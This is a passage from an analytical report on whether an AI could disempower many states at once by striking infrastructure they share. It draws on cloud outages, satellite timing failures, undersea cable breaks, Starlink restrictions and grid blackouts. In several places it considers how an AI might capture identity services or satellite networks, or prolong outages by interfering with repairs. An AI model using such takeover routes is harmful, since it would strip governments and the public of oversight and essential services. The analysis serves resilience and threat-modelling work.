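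Which centers remain also matters. Five of nine centers are a majority, but the other four might have most of the soldiers, chip factories or nuclear weapons. Analysts can specify which combinations of surviving centers could still resist, then find the smallest set of centers the AI would have to defeat to leave none of those combinations intact. The arithmetic is straightforward, but deciding which combinations could resist takes political and military judgment.

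### Why no one can yet estimate β for states

Engineers can estimate beta and alpha factors for pumps because they have records of many similar pumps over decades. But Ma and colleagues report that common-cause events at US nuclear plants fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about three a year in 2017–2020. That decline is good for safety, but it leaves less recent data for estimating the factors. Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026), in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, found that about a quarter of the estimates for specific causes were too uncertain to use. They suggest using another method in those cases, such as structured expert judgment.

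Separate reactors resemble separate states more than pumps in one reactor do, but the data on them are worse. In a preliminary review of 341 common-cause events from 1989 to 2021, the NRC found that only about 10% involved similar components in different reactor units. Until researchers can properly measure the link between units, the NRC tells analysts to multiply the usual common-cause factors by 0.1. This is some evidence that separation helps, since units at one site often share designs and maintenance practices yet seldom fail together. But using 0.1 for governments would be a mistake, because it is a placeholder and applies to machines that are much more alike than any two states.

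No comparable record exists for states. No AI has defeated one, and the fall of governments to invasion, revolution or bankruptcy may have had little to do with shared infrastructure. The standard models also assume that every member of a group is equally likely to fail, which is false of a group containing both the United States and Tuvalu.

Accident records would probably give too low a β. Wishart and colleagues looked at failures caused by extreme environmental stress, such as debris blocking a plant's water intake. When such a stress caused a failure in a pair of components, both failed about 22% of the time, roughly ten times the average for all causes. They argue that analysts should treat these failures as consequences of the stress instead of as random events. A deliberate attack is more like the debris than like ordinary wear, and an attacker would also look for the causes that affect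 the most centers. β would then depend on what the attacker could find and how quickly the centers noticed and disconnected.

Any effective number for the world's states that is calculated from β therefore depends on an assumed value of β, and is best given as a range, as in the table for nine centers. Cut sets can be found without β, from a list of which services each center uses and what it could use instead. Such a list is hard to complete for a whole government, but much of it can be checked for a particular cloud region, satellite signal or power grid.

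## Cloud platforms used by many governments and firms

Cloud companies rent out computing power, storage and software that run in their own data centers. Governments that rent from the same company may share a running system without knowing it. These companies publish unusually detailed accounts of how they build their systems and why those systems fail, so the cloud is a good place to start checking who depends on what.

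Three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, took 67% of worldwide business spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*. TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* gives their shares for the last quarter of 2025 as 28%, 21% and 14%, or 63% together. Both sources use figures from Synergy Research Group, but the figures may cover slightly different markets, so the rise from 63% to 67% does not necessarily mean that the three companies gained market share.

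Spending is a poor guide to how many governments depend on each company, because a video-streaming firm can spend more on computing than a foreign ministry. Infrastructure figures also leave out office software such as Microsoft 365, which has more than 450 million paid commercial seats, according to Kehoe. Outages provide the clearest evidence of which public bodies share a service, because they show what stops when it fails.

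### Why two data centers can have one point of failure

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, groups its data centers into availability zones and those zones into regions. AWS (2024) describes an availability zone as one or more data centers with their own power, cooling and network connections. Zones in the same region can be about 100 kilometers apart, so that one flood or fire shouldn't reach two of them. AWS also updates the software in each zone at a different time. Each region has at least three zones and is largely independent of the other regions.

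These barriers don't always contain local accidents. In May 2026, overheating shut down servers in a single AWS zone in Northern Virginia. Later that month, lightning disrupted cooling in one of Microsoft's western US regions and forced shutdowns in two zones. Financial Express reports both incidents, citing an outage tracker that put each at about 22 hours.

Distance helps much less with the services that control a customer's systems. An identity service checks who is making a request and whether they are allowed to make it. A naming service turns a web address into the numerical address of a server, and traffic routing sends each request to a server that works. AWS divides most services into a control plane, which makes changes such as adding a user, and a data plane, which does the everyday work. If the control plane fails, the data plane can keep running, but customers can't make those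 changes.

AWS runs the systems that deliver its global services (data planes) in many places, but keeps some of the systems that configure them (control planes) in only one. According to AWS's *Global services*, the Northern Virginia region hosts the control planes for public DNS and for identity in all of AWS's commercial regions. If those control planes fail, existing users on other continents should still be able to sign in, but their employers may be unable to add users or redirect traffic to another site.

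Suppose the government of Orland runs its tax system in one AWS region and keeps a copy of its records in another. If the first region fails, the recovery plan is for staff to start servers in the second, give them the right permissions and point the public web address to them. The last two steps depend on control planes in Northern Virginia, so if those are down, Orland can't switch to its second region. Tavis could be stuck at the same time for the same reason, even if it uses two entirely different regions.

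Orland can avoid this by preparing everything in advance. AWS re:Post's *Reducing Control Plane Dependencies in US-EAST-1* recommends keeping spare servers running, locking emergency login details in a vault and setting up automatic switching that needs no changes during a crisis. In its example, a customer that needs six servers runs nine across three zones, so that losing a zone still leaves six. An agency with a tight budget may decide against paying for 50% more servers.

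AWS separates some groups of regions more firmly. AWS's *Partitions* explains that the company's Chinese regions and US government regions each have a separate identity service, so a login from one group doesn't work in another. A failure of the identity service for the commercial regions should therefore not affect a US agency in the government regions.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

AWS's Northern Virginia region failed on the night of 19 October 2025. The company's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* traces the failure to the naming record for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. The record lists the database's addresses and needs constant updating. One program draws up new lists, and three others copy the latest list into the record. Each of the three runs in its own availability zone so that updates continue if one fails.

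That night, one of the three programs was running very late. It wrote an old list over a newer one while a second program was clearing out old lists. The second program then deleted the list that had just gone into use, which left the record empty. The automation couldn't repair the record, so engineers fixed it by hand. The three programs ran at separate sites, but this redundancy couldn't protect the record because they all wrote to it.

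Engineers found the fault in 50 minutes and restored the record in under three hours, but the whole event lasted about 14.5 hours. While the database was unreachable, the system that starts new servers had lost track of the machines it managed, and it was overwhelmed by the backlog when the database came back. AWS had no established procedure for that situation. Later, faulty health checks took working equipment out of service.

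Servers that were already running stayed up throughout, as the separation of control and data planes is meant to ensure. Customers with copies of their databases in other regions could still use those copies, although updates to and from Northern Virginia lagged. But some problems affected other regions. For about an hour and a half, customers of an AWS data-analysis service could not run queries with ordinary user credentials in any region, because a defect made the service depend on the identity system in Northern Virginia. AWS's customer support system switched to another region as planned, but then locked out legitimate customers because it received invalid account data.

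TechTarget's *Cloud outages expected to be the new normal in 2026* counts more than 17 million user reports and names Netflix and Snapchat among the services that failed. Britain's tax authority also had trouble with its online services, though a tax authority can usually tolerate a day's delay in receiving forms.

Afterwards AWS turned off the naming automation in every region until it could fix the flaw. The other regions apparently had the same flaw, but the unlucky timing that triggered it had occurred only in Northern Virginia.

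### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

Connections to Microsoft's online office services pass through gateway servers. Microsoft maintains two gateway systems so that services can move from one to the other. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* quotes a Microsoft statement that calls the two systems "independent and heterogeneous." But according to the preliminary report explained in Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), Exchange Online, the email service, could not fall back on the second system "for scale reasons."

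The defect that had gone unnoticed since July came from a change to the Windows software on the gateway servers and could make them freeze under heavy load. Newer machines with more processor cores were the most vulnerable. Microsoft missed the defect because it had tested the change on weaker machines with different traffic.

Three other conditions then coincided. At 01:07 UTC on 12 November, a routing problem in the eastern United States made Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, switch automatically to the gateway that Exchange Online used. Nearly 14% of that gateway's capacity was out of service. Microsoft first blamed an unrelated fault for the missing capacity, but its final report attributes it to planned maintenance (Microsoft, 2026). Then North American traffic reached its daily peak. The company says that without the defect, its systems would normally have coped with all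 three conditions together.

Servers began to lock up, and the main outage started at 16:20 UTC. The failure cascaded through North America, and when capacity there ran out, traffic moved to other regions and overloaded their servers. At the worst point, more than 80% of the North American servers were unresponsive, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*. Early accounts had applied that figure to the whole gateway. A mechanism that should have contained the failure also failed, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm*.

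Restarting the servers didn't help, because waiting connections overwhelmed them as soon as they came back. Microsoft's usual tools could not quickly undo a change that was months old, so engineers had to write a fix and apply it to the servers in groups. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* lists five steps for each server: take it out of service, restart it, install the fix, restart it again and put it back. Engineers began reversing the faulty change at 07:20 UTC on 13 November, 15 hours into the outage. Microsoft says the disruption ended at 16:10 UTC, after 23 hours and 50 minutes.

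More than 90 countries and territories each produced at least 1,000 user reports, according to Kehoe. These figures count complaints, and the outage was not total everywhere. According to the summary of the final report in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, severity varied by region, time and type of connection, and access was sometimes partial or intermittent. Microsoft also kept trying to deliver delayed mail for 48 hours instead of the usual 24, and found no business messages permanently lost.

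The Microsoft outage left public bodies in many countries without email and disrupted the work that relied on it. Singapore's government email went down and Japan's government switched to telephones, according to AsiaOne's *Microsoft struggles to restore services as outage hits companies and governments worldwide* (2026). Courts in the Philippines, Australia and Singapore answered messages late and opened emergency phone lines, according to ABC Color's *Tribunales, bancos e instituciones de Asia-Pacífico se paralizan por la caída* (2026). New Zealand's immigration service paused visa processing. In the United States, staff at the House of Representatives said the outage ended the day's legislative work, and law enforcement agencies had trouble processing bail payments, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained*.

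Health services had the most serious problems. IBTimes Australia reports that the outage affected hundreds of British hospitals, doctors' practices and community services. Some canceled operations, and some staff used paper records. The outage also disrupted urgent referrals for cancer and other conditions. But most of the service kept going. Cuthbertson's *All the major organisations affected by the Microsoft outage* reports that the NHS expected patients' appointments to continue as planned.

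The effects on police and security agencies matter most for coercive power. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that some British police forces lost email and online crime reporting, but people could still phone them, including on the emergency number. In Australia, the outage affected both the federal police and ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency. The responsible minister said the impact was "very much on email systems", according to The Standard's *Microsoft outage spills into Asia-Pacific business hours despite 'partial recovery'*. An intelligence agency would be unlikely to disclose a more serious impact, so the minister's statement is only modest evidence that ASIO's operations continued normally.

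Every customer also depended on the same repair team. Australia invoked an agreement with Microsoft to seek priority during the recovery, according to Khaleej Times' *Can businesses rely on cloud services after Microsoft's global outage?* (2026). Such an agreement can help one government recover sooner, but if fifty governments had one, most would still have to wait.

### Fires and drone strikes

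South Korea's government had a similar problem without relying on a foreign cloud company. On 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire at the National Information Resources Service, a government data center in Daejeon, while workers were moving the backup batteries. Firefighters took about 22 hours to put it out. The fire directly damaged 96 government systems, and officials shut down the rest of the center to protect it. They initially counted 647 systems offline and later raised the total to 709.

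The shutdown disrupted the main website for official documents, mobile identity cards and the postal bank, among other services. The postal bank was working again within about two days, but around half of the systems were still down three weeks after the fire. Civil servants permanently lost 858 terabytes of files from a shared storage service called G-Drive, which had no outside backup because of its size. People could still telephone the emergency services and apply for documents on paper at local offices, and the government could still direct the response.

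Dozens of South Korean agencies had their own leaders and budgets but relied on the same data center. A government that leaves a foreign provider, as some in Europe are doing, could recreate this weakness by moving all its systems into one national data center. Still, the fire was a domestic failure, so it could have removed at most one state from a count of the world's states.

Data centers have also become targets in war. In March 2026, physical damage disabled AWS's regions in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The tracker cited by Financial Express attributes the damage to drone strikes, and its update of 10 November, more than eight months later, still listed both incidents as open. AWS had declared that neither region could reliably support customers' applications, and some data stored only there could not be restored. Customers who had kept copies elsewhere were much better off,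 which is some evidence that having separate regions protects customers against physical damage.

### Wide failures have been short, and long ones local

Premise 1, that many power centers share dependencies, holds for office work. Ministries, courts, police forces and a legislature on several continents used the same email service. None of these reports describes an armed force losing the ability to command its troops. Some militaries may secretly depend on commercial clouds, but an email outage would reveal little about that.

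How much governments share also depends on the function. For email, all the governments that used Exchange Online were close to a single target. For answering emergency calls, Britain and Japan remained separate targets, because the Microsoft failure didn't take down either country's telephones. An effective number calculated from the email failure alone would badly understate how many independent police forces there were.

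Premise 2, that one actor could disable a shared dependency for all its users at about the same time, has weaker support. The Microsoft outage shows that a single defect can disrupt users around the world within hours, but not that anyone could cause such a failure at will, since this one required an unnoticed flaw and several unplanned conditions. Microsoft is also dividing its gateways into smaller parts that fail separately, to make a repeat less likely.

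The failures that spread furthest were also the easiest to reverse. Microsoft's and AWS's machines were intact, so the companies only had to correct their software, which took a day or less. The fire and the drone strikes destroyed equipment and data, and recovery took weeks or months, but the direct damage stayed in a few places. None of these four failures was both widespread and lasting, and an AI would need one that was both to defeat many states through the cloud.

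An intelligent opponent might make a software failure last longer. Microsoft's engineers took almost a day to recover from one when nobody was working against them and they could trust their tools and each other's messages. If an AI had been interfering with the repairs, recovery would have taken at least that long.

None of the four tested what happens when someone takes control of a provider, either. Whoever controls a provider's identity service can decide which users to admit and which to lock out while everything appears to work normally. Telephones were a good fallback in November because everyone could see that email was down. Officials would have less reason to switch to telephones if email still worked but an AI was reading or altering the messages.

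## Satellite timing and undersea cables

A government that keeps all its data at home still shares satellite timing and undersea cables with most other governments. Many of its machines set their clocks by signals from satellites that another state operates, and its traffic with other continents runs through the cables. They carry more than 99% of intercontinental data, according to *Report of the Working Groups* (2026), which the ITU, the UN's agency for digital technologies, produced with the cable industry. Only four satellite navigation systems cover the whole world, compared with more than 600 cable systems, but losing a timing signal can take longer to cause problems than losing a cable. A good clock can keep time without its signal for hours or even months, while a country that loses its only cable is affected immediately.

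### How satellites supply position and time

A navigation satellite carries atomic clocks and continually broadcasts the time and its own position. Radio signals travel about 300 meters in a microsecond (a millionth of a second), so a receiver can work out how far away a satellite is from how late the signal arrives. The receiver's own clock is cheap and slightly wrong, though, and its error adds the same amount to every distance. If a receiver at position (x, y, z) has a clock that runs ahead by b, the distance it measures to satellite i is

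dᵢ = √((x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² + (z − zᵢ)²) + cb

where c is the speed of light. There are four unknowns (x, y, z and b), so the receiver needs four satellites. Solving the equations gives it the exact time as well as its position. A receiver on a rooftop that already has its position stored needs only one satellite to get the time.

Many industries use these signals only for the time. Many phone masts send and receive on the same frequency by switching rapidly between the two. Neighboring masts have to switch together so that one doesn't transmit while another is receiving. Many 5G networks need every mast to stay within about 1.5 microseconds of a common reference to do this. Grid operators compare electrical waves at the same instant in places hundreds of kilometers apart, which helps them find faults. Trading firms timestamp each order so that regulators can work out who traded first. EU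 rules let high-frequency traders' clocks differ by up to 100 microseconds from Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the global time standard.

### How long a clock can carry on alone

When a receiver loses the signal, its local clock keeps running on its own, in what engineers call holdover. The clock slowly drifts, and how long it stays useful depends on its quality and how much error the user can accept. The table uses round figures for three types of clock, assuming each starts exactly right and then runs fast or slow at a constant rate.

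| Type of clock | Error in its rate | Drift per day | Time until 1.5 microseconds off | Time until 100 microseconds off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good quartz | 1 part in 10^10 | 8.6 microseconds | 4 hours | 12 days |
| Rubidium | 1 part in 10^11 | 0.86 microseconds | 42 hours | 4 months |
| Cesium | 1 part in 10^13 | 0.009 microseconds | 6 months | Decades |

Real clocks are less steady than this because they age and respond to temperature, but users still differ greatly in how long they could rely on them. A phone company with quartz clocks in its masts could have trouble on the first day, while a trading firm with the same clocks could stay within the rules for more than a week. Cesium clocks are too expensive to put in every mast, so companies that own them usually keep a few at central sites and send the time to their other sites over their own networks.

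Holdover also begins only when the receiver detects that something is wrong. If a false time looks plausible, the clock will follow it.

### Two failures that stayed within one system

The United States runs GPS, the European Union runs Galileo, China runs BeiDou and Russia runs GLONASS. Each system has its own satellites, control centers and chain of command. GPS and Galileo have each had a serious control failure, and neither failure spread to another system.

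The GPS failure began on 25 January 2016. Operators had just removed the oldest satellite from service, and a fault in the ground software put a wrong correction into the signals of 15 others, half of those available. Receivers use this correction to convert GPS's internal time to UTC. *GPS Receiver Impact from the UTC Offset (UTCO) Anomaly* (Kovach, Mendicki and colleagues) puts the error at about 13 microseconds and its duration at nearly 14 hours. The error didn't affect positioning, which relies on the internal time. But *The effects of the January 2016 UTC offset anomaly on GPS-controlled clocks* (Yao, Lombardi and colleagues, 2017) reports that many thousands of GPS-controlled clocks were wrong. An error of that size is almost nine times the limit for a 5G mast, but well within the limit for a high-frequency trader.

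The bad data went out worldwide, but they carried a reference date in May 2014, and such data are normally valid for only six days. Many receivers checked the date and ignored the correction, so the error harmed only users whose receivers didn't check. Kovach and colleagues also found that every place on Earth could receive correct data from at least one other satellite throughout the failure.

The US Air Force, which ran GPS, confirmed the problem more than eight hours after it began, according to a statement reproduced by the British timing company Chronos Technology (2016). User reports had alerted the operators. Once they understood the fault, they corrected all 15 satellites in about an hour and a half.

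Galileo's failure in July 2019 lasted much longer. According to the European GNSS Service Centre, its navigation and timing services stopped for six days because malfunctioning ground equipment disrupted the time and orbit predictions that the satellites broadcast. Galileo has two control centers, in Italy and Germany, but the disruption affected both, according to DLR (2019), the German space agency that hosts one of them. The satellites were healthy, and the search-and-rescue service kept working.

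The outage probably did users little harm, because Galileo was still in a pilot phase and receivers used it alongside other systems. berthub.eu's *The July Galileo Outage* calculates that Galileo could be down for 6.9 days in any 30 and still meet its published minimum performance levels.

If the threat is an operator's mistake, the four satellite navigation systems are close to four independent sources of time for anyone whose receiver can use them all. Two failures are not much evidence, but neither spread to another system. Many timing receivers use only GPS, though, so their owners have just one source. Most states also have no satellite navigation system of their own, so they depend on another state's willingness to keep broadcasting.

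### Jamming affects all four systems, but only in one region

GPS, Galileo and BeiDou broadcast some of their main civilian signals in the same frequency band, and GLONASS broadcasts in a nearby one. A single chip that can use all four is therefore cheap to build, and most new phones have one. But radio noise can block all four at once, so a receiver that uses all of them may have hardly more protection against a nearby jammer than a receiver that uses one. A flaw in a popular chip could also affect the use of all four in every device that contains it.

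On 9 November 2026, aircraft over the Netherlands, Belgium, eastern England and northwestern Germany lost satellite navigation for about 20 minutes. IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026) reports around 50 affected aircraft, while UA.News' *GPS interference over the Netherlands affected about 80 aircraft* (2026) cites the higher count by data analyst John Wiseman. Wiseman's group later raised its count to about 140, according to Freedom Bunker's *‘First Time This Far West’* (2026). Seven aircraft approaching Amsterdam had trouble with their satellite-based landing procedures, but all landed safely.

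The signal apparently came from a ship in the North Sea. A former naval intelligence officer blamed a Russian warship escorting three cargo ships, but Wiseman's analysis neither supports nor excludes this. Ramsey Faragher, who heads the Royal Institute of Navigation, said Britain was lucky the source was so far offshore, because the distance protected the country's mobile networks and digital radio.

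Jamming is much more common farther east. On 3 November 2026, an interference map showed jamming along almost all of NATO's eastern border, according to Antena 3's *Bruiaj masiv al GPS-ului de-a lungul întregului Flanc Estic al NATO* (2026). Denmark recorded more disruptions in August than ever before, and they lasted longer. One cargo ship in the Baltic lost GPS for about 24 hours.

Radio signals at the frequencies used for satellite timing travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth blocks a jammer at sea level from reaching most receivers on the ground. It can affect aircraft at much greater distances because they fly high enough to be in its line of sight. Premise 2 requires one actor to reach all users at once, but a single jammer can disrupt only a region.

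Spoofing, or broadcasting false navigation signals, is more like capturing a system than causing an outage. Antena 3 reports that spoofed drones can miscalculate their positions and stray toward the Baltic states and Finland. A receiver that accepts the false signal detects no failure that would trigger a switch to holdover or another system.

### Ground-based backups

Aviation has kept the best backups, and most airports can guide aircraft down with radio signals from the ground. Tartu in Estonia lacked a suitable alternative in April 2024, when GPS interference prevented two Finnair aircraft from landing. The airline suspended its flights there until June, when the airport had installed navigation systems that don't use GPS, according to Pravda Ukrainy's *Thousands of passenger flight signals jammed over war zones*.

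Backups for satellite timing are patchier. Loran, an older navigation system, used powerful ground transmitters, whose signals are much harder to jam than those from space. Chronos Technology monitored eLoran, the modern version, during the 2016 GPS error and found it unaffected. But the United States had switched off its Loran transmitters in 2010, and several European countries had done the same by the end of 2015. China has kept similar transmitters. The British government, asked about the North Sea jamming, said it was putting £155 million into resilience. Until governments build such systems again, many Western users will have to rely on good clocks and on time signals sent by fiber from national laboratories.

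### Hundreds of cables but few repair ships

Cables are harder to disable together because there are so many of them. Burdette (2026), in *How Many Submarine Cables Are There, Anyway?*, counts 607 systems in service in September 2026 and another 102 planned. Cables have 150 to 200 faults a year, and human activity at sea, mainly fishing and anchoring, causes more than 80% of them, according to TechCentral's *The lone ship guarding Africa's internet*. Most users never notice, because operators move the traffic to other cables.

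Many cables nevertheless run close together. Business Standard's *An oceanic task* quotes a retired Indian admiral who says that about 13 of India's 18 cables come ashore along six kilometers of beach in Mumbai. Around 90% of Brazil's cables come ashore in one city, Fortaleza. TeleGeography's *Submarine Cable Map 2026* lists about two dozen systems that connect through Egypt, some still under construction. A single earthquake or storm in places like these could break several cables, even if rival companies own them.

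Cable owners also share repair ships, parts suppliers and technicians. The ITU counts about 70 ships that could repair a cable, but many mainly lay new cables or are too old for active service, and only 20 to 25 are available mainly for repairs. The only dedicated repair ship stationed permanently in Africa is based in Cape Town and can take more than ten days to reach a fault in the north of the continent. Spare parts have to match the original cable exactly, and a few manufacturers account for more than 95% of production. Fewer than 1,000 people are fully qualified to join cables from different makers.

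Repairs have also become slower to start. ITU reports that the average wait rose from less than 20 days in 2012 to more than 50 in 2024, although the numbers of faults and ships hardly changed. It attributes the increase mainly to permits and other regulations. From 2007 to 2024, the average wait was 22.7 days but the median was only eight, because a few very long delays pulled up the average.

If each repair occupies a ship for two weeks, 200 faults a year would keep 22 ships busy for about 18 weeks each, which the fleet can easily manage. But if 100 cables broke at once, the same ships would need about nine weeks to mend them, even if they were in the right places and had all the parts. In practice it would probably take longer. War on the Rocks' *Who Repairs the Internet in Wartime?* notes that Vietnam needed nine months to recover fully after five of its international cables failed in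 early 2023.

War would make repairs harder still. In March 2024, an African telecom company said that permission to repair its cable in the Red Sea could take eight weeks, and ships did not finish the work until July. In much of the Pacific, repairs depend on an agreement with three operators, one of them a majority Chinese-owned company in Shanghai. If China and the United States were at war, their allies might no longer be able to use the same ships.

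### Tonga, the Red Sea and the incidents of 2026

A volcanic eruption in January 2022 severed Tonga's only international cable, leaving the country almost entirely offline for five weeks. Full restoration took almost 18 months, according to War on the Rocks. Tonga's remoteness, a shortage of ships and dangerous conditions delayed the repair.

In September 2025, two cables failed near Jeddah in the Red Sea, on one of the busiest routes between Europe and Asia. TRT World's *Red Sea cable cuts paralyse internet access in Asia, Middle East* reports that internet users in India, Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates had slower connections. Microsoft warned of delays in the Middle East but said traffic on other routes was unaffected. These countries stayed online because they had other cables.

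Incidents since then have followed the same pattern:

- **Alaska:** a cable near the Aleutian island of Unalaska broke in December 2025, and thousands of people lost mobile and internet service. The company repaired it about two weeks later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *GCI Fiber Line Break Repaired After Alaskan Blizzard* (2026).
- **Pakistan:** a fault in one cable degraded internet service in 2026, and operators rerouted the traffic. Iran had called cables through the nearby Strait of Hormuz legitimate targets a few weeks earlier, but Tom's Hardware's *Pakistan undersea cable failure causes internet outage near Strait of Hormuz* found no indication of sabotage.
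- **Central Africa:** a cable failed on 29 October 2026 between the two Congos. Congo Telecom switched to backup links and reported no disruption for customers, although the repair ship was not due for almost two weeks, according to Nigerian Tribune's *WACS Submarine Cable repairs enter critical phase*.

A country that loses all its undersea cables still has its internal networks. If phone masts still have electricity, local calls can continue, and so can radio broadcasts, domestic fiber links and any service whose servers are inside the country. A government that keeps its payroll and identity records at home can still pay its soldiers, while one that rents both systems from a foreign cloud company may be unable to log in to them. Alaska shows that even local phone service can fail if it depends on equipment at the other end of the cable.

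Losing cables is unlikely to disempower a government that has kept its essential systems at home. Tonga's government continued to govern after the country lost its cable connection. The greater danger may be to cooperation between governments. Cable failures could keep them from warning one another or planning together, which would help an AI fighting several states even if every government remained in power.

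### Starlink as a fallback that many centers share

Satellite internet could fill part of that gap. It has far less capacity than cables, but orders and warnings need very little. The largest network is Starlink, owned by the American company SpaceX. Its satellites pass data to one another by laser, so a message can cross an ocean without using a cable. The Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine's drone warfare vulnerability* (2026) puts the number of Starlink satellites at more than 11,000. SlashGear's *5 Common Problems With Starlink Internet* puts the total number of active satellites at just over 17,000, so one company has close to two-thirds of them.

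Groups with little else in common use Starlink. In Ukraine, the army, hospitals, power companies and the railway use it, according to Último Segundo's *Starlink* (2026). So do a paramilitary force in Sudan's civil war and Iranians who smuggled in terminals to get around their government's internet shutdown. An island state that buys Starlink terminals in case its cable breaks becomes harder to isolate, but if ten island states do this, they all rely on the same fallback.

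On 24 July 2025, a software fault cut off Starlink users around the world for about two and a half hours (ActuNiger, *Panne historique chez Starlink*). Like the cloud software failures, this outage was widespread but short. Another outage, on 3 September 2026, may have lasted several hours but seems to have been partial. *Starlink-Störung zum 3. September 2026?* (Born, 2026) relays a report from a company that lost its connection at two of its nine Starlink sites.

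Deliberate restrictions have been narrower. In September 2022, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, told an engineer to cut coverage in parts of Ukraine that its army was trying to retake, according to a Reuters investigation summarized in Mint's *Russia-Ukraine war*. SpaceX has not confirmed this. Reuters' sources said staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals, surveillance drones lost their connection, and artillery units struggled to aim. An attempt to surround Russian troops in the town of Beryslav failed, though Ukraine later recaptured the town and the city of Kherson.

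A longer restriction began on the night of 13 October 2026. Terminals in Ukraine lost their connection when they moved faster than about 160 kilometers per hour, which disabled many drones but left slower equipment online. The restriction affected both Starlink and Starshield, the military version, which relies on the same network. One Ukrainian corps canceled some operations, according to Business Today's *Elon Musk ordered Starlink slowdown in Ukraine*, and President Zelenskyy said civilians died because interceptors could no longer stop as many Russian drones. Service returned to its earlier speeds on 24 October.

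Who gave the order is still disputed. Meduza's *Order to restrict Starlink’s operations in Ukraine came from White House* (2026) cites Reuters' unnamed sources, one of whom said the order did not come from President Trump himself. The Secretary of State denied that the White House was responsible. Musk said the US military or the president decided any limits on Starshield, while the defense secretary suggested Ukraine had to comply with the terms of service.

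This is a closer test of capture than any of the cloud failures, because someone who controlled a working service restricted one user while others stayed connected. Ukraine's engineers had nothing to repair, and access returned only after ten days of political pressure. An AI that captured the network could ignore such pressure and restrict many armies at once. Ukraine's armed forces still kept fighting during both restrictions. They had ordinary radio links, which have a shorter range, and the government began looking for other backups during the October restriction.

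## Electric grids

Data centers, phone masts and cable landing stations need electricity, so a blackout can interrupt cloud services and communications at the same time. But the world has many grids, and most of the large ones can fail without directly disturbing the others.

### Generators that turn in step

Most power stations make alternating current with heavy spinning generators. On a connected network, these generators all turn in step, so the current reverses direction at the same rate everywhere. Engineers call such a network a synchronous area. The standard frequency is 50 cycles per second in Europe and 60 in North America.

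If a power station suddenly shuts down, the remaining generators make up the difference at first from the energy in their spinning parts, and they all slow down together. The frequency f initially changes at the rate

df/dt = −f × ΔP / (2HS)

where ΔP is the missing power, S is the generators' total rated power, and H is their inertia, the number of seconds for which the spinning parts alone could supply that rated power. Suppose H is 2.5 seconds, which is within the range that *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026) gives for Spain and Portugal just before their 2025 blackout. If a tenth of the rated power disappears from a 50-cycle grid, the frequency falls by one cycle per second in the first second. Automatic systems then have only a few seconds to add supply or disconnect customers. The frequency also falls at power stations a thousand kilometers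 away, so a fault in one country can cause trouble in another.

Generators in separate synchronous areas don't turn in step with each other, but the areas can still trade electricity through direct-current links, which convert alternating current to direct current and back. If one area fails, its neighbor has to replace any power it was importing from that area, but the frequency disturbance doesn't cross the link.

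Counting only the large ones, there are at least 18 synchronous areas:

| Region | Large synchronous areas |
|---|---|
| Europe and northern Asia | Continental Europe; the Nordic countries; Great Britain; Ireland; Russia and eight other countries |
| The rest of Asia, and Australia | Northern China; India; Java and Bali; eastern Japan; western Japan; eastern Australia |
| The Americas | Eastern North America; western North America; Texas; Québec; Brazil; Chile |
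| Africa | Southern Africa |

Electric grids vary greatly in size. Continental Europe's grid serves more than 400 million customers in 32 countries, while Chile's serves one country. Many islands and remote places, such as the Azores and parts of Alaska, have small grids of their own.

Countries in the same synchronous area share a single running grid. Operators in different areas run separate grids but buy equipment and control software from some of the same companies, so their grids may share design flaws.

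### How Spain and Portugal lost all their power

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all electricity. An expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published its final report on 20 March 2026. The panel's briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), describes the blackout as the first in Europe caused by excessive voltage and identifies no single root cause.

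Frequency is nearly the same throughout a synchronous area, but voltage varies from place to place. Operators control voltage with reactive power, which moves back and forth between lines and equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, while lightly loaded lines produce reactive power and raise it.

In the half hour before the blackout, power and frequency swung back and forth on the grid in two episodes. Spanish operators damped the swings by reducing exports to France and connecting 11 more lines, according to *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026). These measures left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage.

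Spain had several ways to lower the voltage, but they were too weak or too slow. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. Several large conventional plants met their reactive power targets less than 75% of the time. Shunt reactors also absorb reactive power, but operators had to switch them on by hand. Only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, partly because operators had disconnected some reactors when the voltage dipped during the swings.

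The safety margin was also thin. Spain allowed its main grid to reach 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, and generators only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440. Some disconnected at lower voltages because their owners had set the protective devices too low.

The collapse took about 90 seconds. The times below come from POWER's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, except the last, which is from Digital Substation.

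| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large wind and solar plants reduce output by about 500 megawatts and absorb less reactive power |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 megawatts |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Plants in several regions disconnect, removing 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
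| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects |
| 12:33:29 | The blackout is complete |

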